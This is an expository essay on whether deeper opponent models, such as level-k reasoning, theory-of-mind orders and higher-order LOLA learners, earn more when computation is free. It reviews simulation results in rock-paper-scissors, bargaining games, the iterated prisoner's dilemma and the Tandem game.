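# Do deeper opponent models pay when computation is free? Wrong models and limited observation

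## What is a deeper model of an opponent, and what does free computation change?

An opponent model is an agent's prediction of how another agent, whether a rival or a partner, will act or learn. Such predictions matter when an agent's best choice depends on what another agent chooses, as when drivers meet at a junction or two programs bargain. A simple model can count what the other agent has done so far and expect more of the same. But the other agent may be predicting too, and a more careful agent will then want a model of the other's model. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) illustrate this nesting in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* with Alice, who plans a surprise party for Bob without knowing that he has found out. Anyone who keeps track of that situation holds a belief about what Alice believes Bob believes.

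The number of nested models is the agent's depth (also called its level or order). Depth has no logical upper limit, but people seem to stop after a step or two. The usual explanation is that thinking takes time and effort, and that beyond some point another step gains too little to justify them. Whether greater depth would help if thinking took no time or effort is less settled.

### Depth in actions

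Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the ladder of levels. A level-0 player throws rock out of habit, without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player has noticed the habit and throws paper. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and throws scissors to beat the paper. A level-3 player expects the scissors and throws rock, the same move as the level-0 player.

In general, a level-k agent plays the best response to a level-(k−1) agent, the best response being the action that earns most against a given opponent. With aₖ for the action at level k and BR for the best response, the definition is

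aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁), starting from a stated action a₀.

A higher level is not necessarily better. Against the player who always throws rock, level 1 wins, level 2 loses and level 3 draws. A player wins by being exactly one level above the opponent, or four, or seven, because the moves repeat every three levels.

If the habit a₀ is paper instead of rock, every action above it on the ladder changes too. Economists often prefer a starting point with no habit. In the simplest version, as Georganas, Healy and Weber describe it, level-0 players choose uniformly at random among all the actions. That works in many games but not in this one, because all three throws earn the same on average against a random player. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) describes a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, in which a type-k player expects a mixture of all the lower types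 and knows their relative shares, but still expects to meet nobody of the same depth. Economists fit both models to people's choices in unfamiliar games. Mohlin reports that most people come out at level 1 or 2, and very few at level 3 or above.

### Depth in learning

In a single round, an agent needs to predict its opponent's action. When agents meet repeatedly, they also change how they play, so each needs to predict the other's learning rule, which is the procedure an agent uses to change its policy after experience.

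Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that determine agent 1's policy, and θ₂ for those of agent 2. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player does better in any single round by defecting, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Five numbers describe a player who remembers one round: the probability of cooperating at the start, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. Let L₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's loss when the two policies meet, so that lower is better. Its gradient ∇₁L₁ points in the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises that loss fastest. A naive learner steps the opposite way:

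Δθ₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The naive learner treats θ₂ as fixed, even if agent 2 is changing it at the same time.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner that looks one step further, and called it LOLA. A LOLA agent evaluates its loss at the point where the other's policy will stand after one naive step:

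L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + s₂), where s₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The term s₂ is the assumed step of agent 2, L₂ is agent 2's loss, and α is now also the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that agent 1 assumes agent 2 uses. The true rate may differ. (Foerster and colleagues work with payoffs, which reverses the signs. The notation here follows Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, who use one α for both purposes to keep things simple.)

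Because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 plays, s₂ depends on θ₁. The gradient of agent 1's new loss with respect to θ₁ therefore includes the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's learning. Acting on that effect is called opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer what another agent learns.

For example, in a toy game, agent 1 controls a number x and agent 2 controls a number y. Agent 1 loses the product xy, and agent 2 gains it. Both numbers start at 1, and the step size α is 0.1. A naive agent 1 sees a slope of y = 1 and moves x by −0.1. A LOLA agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will raise y by αx, so its loss becomes x(y + αx), the slope becomes y + 2αx = 1.2, and the step becomes −0.12. Half of the extra 0.02 comes from prediction, since a higher y makes each unit of x add more to agent 1's loss. The other half comes from shaping, since a smaller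 x makes agent 2 raise y by less. Foerster and colleagues' original rule kept only the shaping half.

LOLA rests on the assumption that the other agent is naive, and the assumption fails as soon as two LOLA agents meet. One obvious repair is to go up a level. In higher-order LOLA, an agent of order n assumes that the other uses order n−1. With h₁ⁿ for the step that agent 1 takes at order n, and h₂ⁿ for agent 2's, the recursion is

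h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)

with a mirror-image line for agent 2. The recursion starts from an opponent that does not move at all, which makes order 0 the naive learner and order 1 LOLA. At order 2 in the toy game, agent 1 expects a LOLA opponent. Such an opponent raises y by only 0.08, because a larger y would provoke agent 1 into cutting x harder, and agent 1's own step comes out at −0.118. At order 3 it is −0.1176. The corrections shrink quickly here. With α above about 0.7 they would grow from order to order instead, which bears on whether two agents can ever settle on matching models of each other.

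The two ladders have the same shape, but one is made of models of an opponent's actions and the other of models of its learning rule. An observer can check a predicted action against the opponent's move in the next round. A model of a learning rule is harder to check, because it predicts how a whole policy will change and the observer sees only the moves that policy produces.

### The cost of going deeper

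Each deeper level of opponent modeling takes more work. In LOLA, each higher order adds another layer of derivatives, and Foerster and colleagues needed third derivatives for second-order LOLA. For people, deeper reasoning takes more effort. Alaoui and Penta (2016) built a theory of when players stop reasoning, in which players act as if they weighed the cost of reasoning further against the benefit. The benefit depends on the game's payoffs, and the cost depends on the player's sophistication.

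Other economists put the same idea in evolutionary terms. Players who reason more deeply must gain enough from it to make up for the effort it takes, or shallower players will displace them. Heller and Mohlin model this trade-off in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, where deeper reasoning lowers a player's fitness but lets the player deceive shallower opponents in some encounters. Three older models suggest that the burden of deeper reasoning may not be the only reason shallow players survive.

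*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models a large population of "dumb" players, who each always play one fixed strategy, and smart players of level n, who anticipate everyone less smart than themselves. Types that earn more multiply faster. In the main model, thinking is free, but the dumb players never die out as long as there is a finite highest level of smartness. Wherever play settles down, some dumb players happen to have the right strategy and earn as much as the smart ones, so "being right is just as good as being smart", as Stahl puts it. Stahl then adds a payoff penalty for smartness. If the penalty rises with every level and without limit, all types above some finite level disappear. One weakness of the argument is that the population plays the same game repeatedly, which favors players who have the right strategy by luck.

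Mohlin asks about games that players have not met before, and leaves costs out on purpose. Whether depth pays then turns on the kind of game:

- In a coordination game, where matching the other player is best, all types above level 0 choose the same action and earn the same.
- In games like Hawk-Dove, where it pays to do the opposite of what most others do, no stable population consists of a single type, and shallow players live on beside deep ones.
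- In the Travelers' Dilemma two players each name a number. Both receive the lower number, plus a bonus for whoever named it and minus a penalty for the other, so each wants to undercut the other by one. Here the population ends up at the highest levels, provided that players cannot see one another's type.

The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), keeps the main finding that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. Mohlin notes that the case for the lower types would only be stronger if computation were not free.

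*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) gives the result most favorable to sophistication. Its players move in turn through a fixed game tree, but new outcomes keep appearing at the ends of the branches. Naive players know their own payoffs and start afresh in every new situation. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and carry that knowledge into new games. In the long run, the sophisticated players who use this knowledge well take over, even if sophistication lowers their payoff by a small fixed amount in every game.

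The result holds only when new outcomes appear at a moderate rate. Each new outcome adds a modest number of comparisons to learn but a very large number of possible games, so at moderate rates sophisticated players can keep up and naive players cannot. If there are too few rounds between new outcomes, nobody can learn the others' preferences, and if there are very many, naive players have already met nearly every situation that comes up. The result also compares only players who learn what others want with players who do not, so it remains open whether a third or fourth level of nesting would add anything.

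The burden of computation is therefore one good reason to stop at a shallow model, but it cannot be the only one. Stahl and Mohlin find shallow players who survive even when computation is free, and Robalino and Robson find sophisticated players who win despite this burden.

Cheap computation is a realistic assumption for AI agents. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in the price of language-model tokens between 2020 and 2026, although flagship models do not follow the trend.

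### What depth needs besides computation

Free computation, taken literally, lets an agent instantly work out any best response and any derivative at any depth, but it gives the agent no new information about the other agent. To benefit from a deeper model, the agent also needs a correct starting rule for the lowest level, a correct idea of the other agent's depth, and enough observations to establish both.

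An agent can calculate perfectly and still lose if it assumes the wrong starting rule. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors is at level 1, expects rock, and throws paper. A level-2 agent has the right depth. If it believes that thoughtless players throw rock, it expects paper, plays scissors and wins. If it believes that they throw paper, it expects scissors, plays rock and loses. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), who simulated agents of different depths in *Theory of Mind*, acknowledge that the choice of the lowest level in their own model is somewhat arbitrary and that the behaviour of every higher level follows from it. For LOLA, the starting rule is a gradient step of an assumed size. If an opponent learns in some quite different way, say by trying random changes and keeping those that work, no order of LOLA describes it. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that the true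 behaviour or learning rule is not among those it allows.

Depth is a separate matter, since an agent can know exactly how the ladder starts and still misjudge where its opponent stands on it. With unlimited computation, the agent can work out what to do against an opponent of each level, but it still has to find out which level it faces. Free computation may even make this harder. When thinking takes effort, the stakes and the opponent's abilities give some hint of where the opponent will have stopped, in the spirit of Alaoui and Penta, but this hint disappears if thinking is free for both sides. In the simulations by Devaine and colleagues, agents at level 2 and above have to learn the opponent's depth from play, and they can consider only opponents shallower than themselves.

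Even when computation is free, a player is limited by what it can observe. A single throw of rock fits a level-0 player with a habit of rock, a level-1 player whose ladder starts from scissors, and a level-2 player whose ladder starts from paper. More thought about that one throw can't tell them apart, though a few more throws might. Identifiability is the question of whether the available observations could ever single out one hypothesis.

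In its basic form, LOLA assumes the agent knows the other player's parameters, θ₂. Foerster and colleagues also give a version in which the agent estimates θ₂ by finding the parameters that make the moves it has seen most probable. But this estimate describes only how the other plays now. To predict the other's next learning step, the agent also needs the other's payoffs and a look-ahead rate, and it must assume that the other learns by gradient steps. Foerster and colleagues add that the higher-order terms are hard to estimate from sampled play because their variance is high. Reducing that variance mainly takes more samples.

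Unlimited computation usually reduces the number of observations an agent needs, because the agent can weigh thousands of hypotheses about its opponent at once and draw every available inference from each move. The agent still cannot detect a difference between possible opponents that has not affected the moves it has seen.

The thesis examined here is that when computation is free, the value of depth depends on the starting rule, the opponent's depth and the number of observations available, and that these conditions are often poor enough that an agent with a deeper model earns no more than one with a shallow model, or earns less. The opposing view is that depth is an advantage when computation is free, because a deep agent can always act as a shallow one would when that is best, so extra levels only add to its options, while an agent that stops early can be exploited by one that goes a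 step further.

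## How much does each extra level gain when depth costs nothing?

Several research groups have had simulated agents of different depths play against one another, scoring them only on payoff, with no penalty for extra reasoning. Most of the groups wanted to explain why people reason about other minds at all, and why they usually stop after a step or two, but their results also test whether depth helps when computation is free. They use the psychological term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about what others believe and want, and they count depth in orders.

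### A belief and a confidence for every order

In the 2013 simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, an agent holds a separate belief for every order up to its own. The order-0 belief is a set of probabilities for the opponent's next move, which the agent estimates from the moves it has seen. An order-0 agent plays whatever earns most against that estimate, so it learns, unlike the level-0 player who throws rock out of habit. The order-1 belief is the agent's guess at what the opponent expects the agent to do. The agent uses this guess to predict the opponent's move, by working out what an order-0 player with those expectations would do. An order-2 agent also works out what an order-1 opponent would do, and each higher order adds a model of an opponent one order below the agent.

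These predictions can disagree, so the agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each order above zero. Suppose an order-1 agent uses the opponent's past moves to predict rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, so it should play paper. But it also thinks the opponent expects it to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1, and a player with those expectations would choose paper. If the agent's confidence in this second prediction is 0.9, it multiplies its original probabilities by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper. This gives 0.05 for rock, 0.93 for paper and 0.02 for scissors, so its best move is now scissors.

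After each game the agent revises its confidence c in each order. With λ for its learning speed, a number between 0 and 1, the rule is

c becomes (1 − λ)c after a wrong prediction, and (1 − λ)c + λ after a right one.

A higher order gets no credit for a correct prediction that a lower order also made. Beliefs shift towards the latest moves at the same speed λ. All confidences start at zero, so every agent begins by playing like an order-0 agent. A deep agent goes back to shallow play if its deeper predictions keep failing. These agents can therefore ignore their extra orders when those orders do not help, which is the flexibility that the case for depth relies on.

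As a simplification, each agent in the model assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as itself, and no agent tries to estimate its opponent's true speed. When the speeds differ, each agent attributes the wrong beliefs to its opponent.

### Rock-paper-scissors, two variants and a bidding game

De Weerd and colleagues used four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does, so an agent can score above zero only by finding a pattern in the opponent's play. In the rock-paper-scissors games, each trial was 20 games in a row against one opponent. They averaged the scores of 500 trials for every combination of the two players' learning speeds, in steps of 0.02. The agent under test was one order deeper than its opponent, and wider gaps gave similar results.

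In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, order 1 beats order 0 on average as long as its own learning speed is above 0.1, and it wins almost every game when both players learn fast. Order 2 does nearly as well against order 1. Order 3 beats order 2, but narrowly. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, its average score exceeds 0.5 only against an opponent that does not learn, and an order-3 agent that learns fast can lose on average to an order-2 agent that learns slowly. When order 4 plays order 3, the agent that learns faster tends to win, whatever its order.

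With only three moves, the best replies repeat every three levels, which might explain why order 3 performed poorly. De Weerd and colleagues tested this with a five-move version in which each move beats exactly one other and loses to exactly one other. The order-3 agent did better than before against opponents that never learn, but its lead over order 2 was still small, and the faster learner again won when order 4 played order 3.

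The next variant, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, also has five moves, but each beats two others and loses to two. A player who expects paper can answer equally well with scissors or lizard, so knowing what the opponent believes is no longer enough to predict their move. Extra depth helped less in this game. Order-2 agents lost to order-1 agents on average when learning was slow, and reliably came out ahead only at learning speeds above 0.7.

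In Limited Bidding, each player must plan when to play five tokens worth 1 to 5, each of which can be used only once. Both players bid one token per round, and the higher token wins. Each trial lasted 50 games because the game is harder to learn. On a scale from −1 to 1, order 2's average score against order 1 was 0.13 lower than order 1's average score against order 0. Order 3 averaged more than 0.1 only against an opponent that did not learn, and order 4 mostly tied with order 3.

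In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, order-1 agents did no better when the opponent's learning speed happened to match their own, so assuming the wrong speed did them little harm. This suggests that a deep agent doesn't always need an accurate model of how its opponent learns, probably because it only has to get the next throw right, and many learning speeds lead to the same throw. An opponent that has just seen a run of papers will expect paper and play scissors, whether it learns quickly or slowly. In the lizard-Spock game and in Limited Bidding, the order-1 agent did score higher when the speeds matched, though it usually won even when they didn't.

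De Weerd and colleagues attribute order 3's small gain to the way the order-2 opponent reacts. Both agents start with order-0 play, find that their first-order predictions are correct, and begin to play like order-1 agents. That makes their second-order predictions correct, so both move up to order-2 play. The order-2 agent has no model of an order-2 player, so all its predictions now fail, and it loses confidence in them and returns to order-0 play. The order-3 agent then drops to order 1 to exploit this, the order-2 agent recognises order-1 play, and the cycle repeats. The order-3 agent has a suitable model for each stage of its opponent's play, but the opponent keeps changing stage.

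De Weerd's agents assume that an opponent's confidence in its own higher orders is always 0.8. An agent with unlimited computation might do better by modeling how that confidence rises and falls. To model it properly, the agent would need the opponent's learning speed and starting beliefs, which the simulation sets at random and no agent can see.

Rock-paper-scissors may also overstate what even the first two orders would be worth to an unlimited agent. In additional runs, de Weerd and colleagues found that a rock-paper-scissors player seems to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its beliefs, and if computation is free, a long memory presumably is too. In Limited Bidding, modelling the opponent's beliefs brought benefits that memory did not.

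### A second order of LOLA

All these agents predict moves, but Foerster and colleagues ran a small test of depth in models of how an opponent learns. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The learners knew each other's policies and could compute exact gradients, so they didn't have to estimate anything from play. Each row of the table gives the named learner's average payoff per round.

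| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | no result |

Moving from naive learning to LOLA raises the payoff against every opponent in the table, but moving from LOLA to second-order LOLA does not. Against LOLA, second-order LOLA models the other agent correctly but earns −1.17, while plain LOLA would have earned −1.04. Against a naive learner, the second-order model is one level too deep, which lowers the payoff to −1.46 from the −1.28 that LOLA earns with the right model.

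Two LOLA agents get the best result in the table when each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. Such pairs mostly learn tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A wrong model can do better than a correct one here because no order of LOLA predicts where learning will end. Each order chooses the update that looks best after the opponent's next step. Many such updates in a row may lead towards cooperation or away from it, and predicting the next step more accurately does not tell the learner which will happen.

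The five pairings are weak evidence. They come from one game and one step size, 0.5, and Foerster and colleagues don't report the spread of the results or a match between two second-order learners. Higher-order corrections depend on the step size, so a smaller one could change the ranking. Foerster and colleagues call the results initial and expect that someone could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules.

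### Negotiation and unpredictable settings

Extra orders have earned more in negotiation. Much of the evidence comes from Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study bargaining. Players cross a board of coloured tiles towards a goal, hand in a chip of the tile's colour for each step, and trade for the chips they lack. In one version, two bidders each make a single offer to a third player, the responder, who accepts the better one or neither, so each bidder has to please the responder and outdo the rival.

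*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, gives an example of what a second order can add. An order-2 bidder foresees a competing offer that an order-1 bidder would miss, because it expects its order-1 rival to take the responder's wishes into account. If it matches that offer, the responder will choose between the two at random, so the bidder has an even chance of earning 40 points, or 20 on average. If it offers the responder more, it keeps 30 points for certain, so it makes the higher offer.

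On 10,000 random boards, order-1 bidders did far better than order-0 bidders, whatever the rival's depth. Order 2 added a much smaller gain, and only if the rival also reasoned about others. Order 3 added nothing consistent. Against an order-0 rival, the order-1 bidder scored best, and deeper bidders did worse because they overestimated the rival. The bidders met each board once and could not learn how deep the rival was, so being exactly one order above it was an advantage, as on the rock-paper-scissors ladder. De Weerd and colleagues also tried bidders who allowed for mistakes and expected the rival only to favour its better offers. These bidders gained less from being exactly one order above, but their scores were no lower overall, even though none of the simulated rivals made mistakes.

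The case for depth is stronger in de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. There the bidders played 1,000 practice games before a game that counted, and the researchers averaged 5,000 such runs in each of three settings. The settings differed in how much changed from one game to the next:

- If the board, the chips and the goals always stayed the same, an order-0 bidder learned from experience which offers the responder would accept. It raised its score by 14.8 points on average against an order-0 rival. An order-1 bidder in its place gained 16.8.
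- If the goals changed, the order-0 bidder had to spread its experience over 12 possible goals for the responder, with about 83 useful observations for each. It now gained only a little, and the advantage of order 1 grew.
- If everything changed, there were 5²⁵ possible boards and past games were no guide. The order-0 bidder gained nothing. An order-1 bidder facing it gained 22.0 points.

In all three settings, orders 2 and 3 brought further gains, at least against rivals who themselves reasoned about others. Order 4 brought none.

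The gap between 22.0 and 0 is partly due to a weak order-0 bidder. It initially believes that the responder will accept anything, and it keeps a separate record for every board, so it never learns that demanding all the chips is a bad offer. A shallow agent that generalised across boards would have done better. Still, a bidder who knows what the responder wants can use that knowledge on a new board, much as Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players use what they know about others' preferences in new games.

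The setting also gave the deeper bidders ideal conditions. Everybody saw all the goals, chips, offers and answers, and formed beliefs about the responder in the same way. A deep bidder was therefore exactly right about what its rival believed, which is seldom true outside a simulation.

The bidders gained little from depth when both had it. With the board fixed, two order-0 bidders gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. Two order-2 bidders gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1. The deeper bidders found better trades, but competition between them passed the benefit on to the responder. So a single bidder can have good reason to go a level deeper, even though neither bidder is better off once the other does the same.

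In another version of Colored Trails, two players take turns making offers on a new board each game, and neither knows the other's goal. Agents gained little from moving from order 0 to order 1 and a great deal from moving to order 2, so the gains did not shrink with each level. An order-1 agent kept talks with an order-0 partner from breaking down, but it did this by accommodating the partner, who took the larger share. An order-2 agent usually did better than an order-1 partner, regardless of who made the first offer or how fast each learned.

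The second order helps in this game because an order-2 agent knows that its partner will read its offers for clues about its goal. Early in the talks, it makes offers it expects the partner to refuse, hoping for a counteroffer it can accept. Against an order-0 partner, which doesn't infer goals from offers, an order-2 agent did no better than an order-1 agent. The order-2 agent also scored no higher when its learning speed matched its partner's, so this is a second case where a wrong assumption about learning speed did little harm.

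The effect of adjusting offers slowly also depended on depth. Each of two order-0 agents did better by adjusting more slowly, but if both stopped adjusting, the talks failed. For two order-2 agents, the learning speed that was best for each also gave the largest combined total. In a related experiment, 27 students bargained with such agents and also used second-order reasoning when their partner was capable of it.

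De Weerd and colleagues later cited the alternating-offers simulations as a case in which higher orders did not lead to higher scores. They suggested that several rounds on one board give a shallow agent time to learn what its partner will accept. Their description of the scores fits pairs of equal depth, since the best total for two order-2 agents was below the best total for two order-0 agents. But it does not fit an order-2 agent with an order-1 partner, which is the relevant comparison for an agent deciding whether to go one level deeper.

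### Competition and coordination

Devaine and colleagues compared the value of depth in a contest and in a coordination game, again with no penalty for depth. Their agents had orders from 0 to 4, and all 25 pairings played up to 512 rounds, with 500 repetitions. The contest was hide and seek, in which the seeker wins by choosing the hider's place. In the coordination game, battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

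In hide and seek, the deeper agent won on average at every order, including order 4 against order 3. An order-1 agent predicted an order-0 agent very well, while the order-0 agent was nearly always wrong about its opponent. But the winning margin shrank as the gap in depth widened, which Devaine and colleagues call an informational cost of sophistication. Deeper agents consider more kinds of opponent and must infer more hidden quantities from the same moves, so their predictions become less accurate even when computation is unlimited.

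These results favour depth more than the rock-paper-scissors results of de Weerd and colleagues, where order 4 had no advantage over order 3. Devaine and colleagues' agents infer how the opponent learns, whereas de Weerd's agents assume it. They also play far more rounds, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because de Weerd and colleagues saw no qualitative change when they extended their trials from 20 games to 100. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell which difference matters.

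In battle of the sexes, having a deeper partner did not hurt the shallower player. Two order-0 agents, or two order-1 agents, failed to coordinate, but agents of different orders did well together. Order-1 agents with deeper partners scored highest, and going beyond order 2 brought no advantage.

Pairs of order-2 agents managed to coordinate even though neither could model the other correctly, since each considers only shallower partners. After some play, one agent typically concluded that its partner was of order 0, and the other that its partner was of order 1. The difference between these incorrect models was enough to break the symmetry, so the two behaved like an unequal pair.

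Devaine and colleagues next let the higher-earning types multiply. If all encounters were contests, the deepest type available took over. If all were coordination games, the population settled into a mixture of orders 1 and 2. In mixed environments, a large enough share of coordination games kept most of the population at these two orders, and longer games reduced the share needed. The limit on depth therefore evolved without any biological penalty for thinking. It also held when the researchers added two other types, one that always played an equilibrium strategy and one that repeated whatever had earned rewards. The equilibrium players never survived, and the reward learners survived only when games were very short.

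Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, also found that selection can favour bounded reasoning in the Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share or let it continue. One condition for their result is that players sometimes make reasoning mistakes.

The 2022 negotiation study offers a reason why deeper opponent models help more in contests than in coordination games. A player in a contest tries to be hard to predict, so an order-0 opponent's simple record of past behaviour works poorly and a better model can improve on it. In a coordination game, such a record is often good enough because the partner tries to be easy to predict.

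### What makes a further level valuable

An extra level can raise an agent's payoff only if it changes what the agent does. It must also describe an opponent the agent may meet, which is why the second order gained nothing against order-0 partners in the negotiations. Recent work on language models suggests that even getting an extra level to change the answer is harder than it looks.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions that researchers use to test higher-order theory of mind in these models. A typical question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four were in the room when the cake last moved, and all know it, that one event answers the question and the nesting adds nothing. The paper therefore counts how many separate events each question depends on. In Hi-ToM, an established test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order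 questions depended on four events, and for 85% the correct answer was the same as the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location.

They then wrote stories in which every level depends on its own event. The average accuracy of four leading language models fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People scored only 6.7% at fourth order, although they had to answer without rereading the stories.

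Much of this weakness comes from processing. You et al. had a language model record once who saw each event and who knew about it, then used a short program to do the nested lookup. Compared with strong prompting methods, this raised accuracy by 22.0 percentage points at fourth order and 38.5 at fifth order. Free computation could therefore remove much of the difficulty language models have with depth. The test doesn't show whether they would earn higher payoffs, because it scores only their answers. Its stories also contain all the evidence the reader needs, while an opponent in a game has no reason to provide it.

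Experience can also replace depth. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a statistical model that learned Colored Trails from records of human play. In comparisons up to order 2, it performed about as well as agents that reason explicitly about other minds. The paper also discusses cooperative counting tasks, where partners have to think about each other while they work out a joint strategy but can stop once they have one, if the rules and the partner stay the same. An agent with many records of similar situations may therefore not need a deeper model, which fits the finding that depth helps little on a fixed Colored Trails board but a lot on new ones.

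Finally, a level can lose its value because the level below it has already removed the opportunity to gain. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives an example from simulated trade. An order-1 agent deceives the other side. An order-2 seller expects deception and protects itself with a cautious pricing policy that hardly responds to what it sees. An order-3 agent understands this caution but can do little about it, and acts much like the order-1 agent.

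## What happens to an error about the other's learning rule as levels are added?

De Weerd's agents often lost little by assuming the wrong learning speed, probably because they only had to predict the next move. A learner such as LOLA has to predict how the other's whole policy will change, and a higher-order learner builds each prediction on the one below. A mistake about the learning rule at the lowest level therefore passes through every level above it to the agent's own behaviour, and it can shrink or grow along the way.

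### The same factor governs errors and levels

Suppose two players each name a number, and each does best by naming half of the other's number. A level-0 opponent names 40, but the agent believes it names 60. At level 1 the agent names 30 when it should name 20, at level 2 it names 15 instead of 10, and at level 3 it names 7.5 instead of 5. The error halves with every level, but so does the gap between the agent's answers at successive levels, which shrinks from 15 to 7.5. If each player did best by naming double the other's number, the error and the gap would both double with every level.

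To put this generally, let Φ be the operation that turns the rule at one level into the rule at the next. For LOLA, Φ takes a pair of predicted steps, one for each agent, and returns the pair of steps that respond to them. Suppose Φ never stretches the distance between two rules by more than a factor q. If h⁰ is the assumed base rule and g⁰ is the true one, then after n levels

distance(hⁿ, gⁿ) ≤ qⁿ × distance(h⁰, g⁰).

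Neighbouring levels also differ by one application of Φ to different inputs, so

distance(hⁿ⁺¹, hⁿ) ≤ qⁿ × distance(h¹, h⁰).

If q is below 1, the effect of a mistake in the base rule fades as levels are added, and so does the effect of each further level. With q = 0.5, all the levels above the fifth can together add at most a sixteenth of what the first level added. If q is above 1, further levels may keep changing the agent's step, but errors may grow too. Both formulas give upper limits, and the real changes can be much smaller.

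*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for learners that predict one another's steps without trying to shape them. At each level, every agent recomputes its gradient step against the policies the others would have after their steps at the level below. For n agents with learning rate η, the factor is ηM(n−1), where M is an upper bound on how fast one agent's gradient changes when the others' parameters change. The levels converge if this factor is below 1. To guarantee convergence, the learning rate has to be 26 times smaller with 27 agents than with two. The same reasoning limits the effect of a wrong starting rule.

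Their experiments, in StarCraft II battles and with simulated robots, mostly fit the idea that higher levels matter less. One level above naive learning brought most of the benefit, and up to three more added little. On two notoriously hard StarCraft maps, the only method to win more than 5% of its battles was an existing algorithm with that one level added. In one test, however, the learners needed more levels to find a better way of playing. All the agents trained together and computed one another's actual updates, so the experiments show how much depth helps when the assumed base rule is right.

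Economists have found a similar division for beliefs about beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Impact of higher-order uncertainty* gives a condition under which the most that beliefs above order k can change a player's equilibrium action falls exponentially with k. In a deep opponent model, the belief about the base rule is one of these high-order beliefs. But the condition does not hold in every game. Their *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* fixes a player's beliefs up to some order and lets the higher ones vary freely. If there is enough uncertainty about the game, the possible outcomes include every one that survives repeated removal of actions that are never a strict best reply. In a game where that procedure removes little, fixing even a hundred levels of belief would leave many outcomes possible.

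### The Tandem game

LOLA also shapes the other's learning, which makes its levels harder to follow. The Tandem game, by Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, is simple enough to work out at every order. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push the pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their losses are

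L₁ = (x+y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x+y)² − 2y.

The squared term is small when x is close to −y, meaning that the riders push the tandem in the same direction. The other term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards, which is easier. Two naive learners come to rest wherever the total s = x + y equals 1. All these points are stable fixed points, meaning that plain gradient learning comes to rest again after a small disturbance.

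LOLA riders overshoot these points. Each pushes forwards expecting the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call arrogant. In 300 runs with a step size of 0.1, LOLA riders ended with an average loss of 4/9, compared with 0 at the fixed points.

The higher orders follow from the definition of the game. Both riders' steps depend only on s, so the step at order n has the form hⁿ = aₙ + bₙs. A rider of order n+1 expects the other to take that step, which would bring the total to aₙ + (1+bₙ)s. Rider 1 therefore expects a loss of

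(aₙ + (1+bₙ)s)² − 2x.

Differentiating this with respect to x and multiplying by −α gives rider 1's step at order n+1:

hⁿ⁺¹ = 2α − 2α(1+bₙ)(aₙ + (1+bₙ)s).

Separating the constant part from the part that depends on s gives

bₙ₊₁ = −2α(1+bₙ)²

aₙ₊₁ = 2α(1 − (1+bₙ)aₙ).

With a and b both zero at the start, the order-0 step is 2α(1−s). The table shows the steps at three look-ahead rates.

| Order | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
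|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.200 − 0.200s | 1 − s | 2 − 2s |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.168 − 0.128s | 1 | 6 − 2s |
| 2 | 0.171 − 0.152s | −s | 14 − 2s |
| 3 | 0.171 − 0.144s | 1 | 30 − 2s |
| 4 | 0.171 − 0.147s | −s | 62 − 2s |

At α = 0.1 the orders settle quickly, and after order 2 the rule hardly changes.

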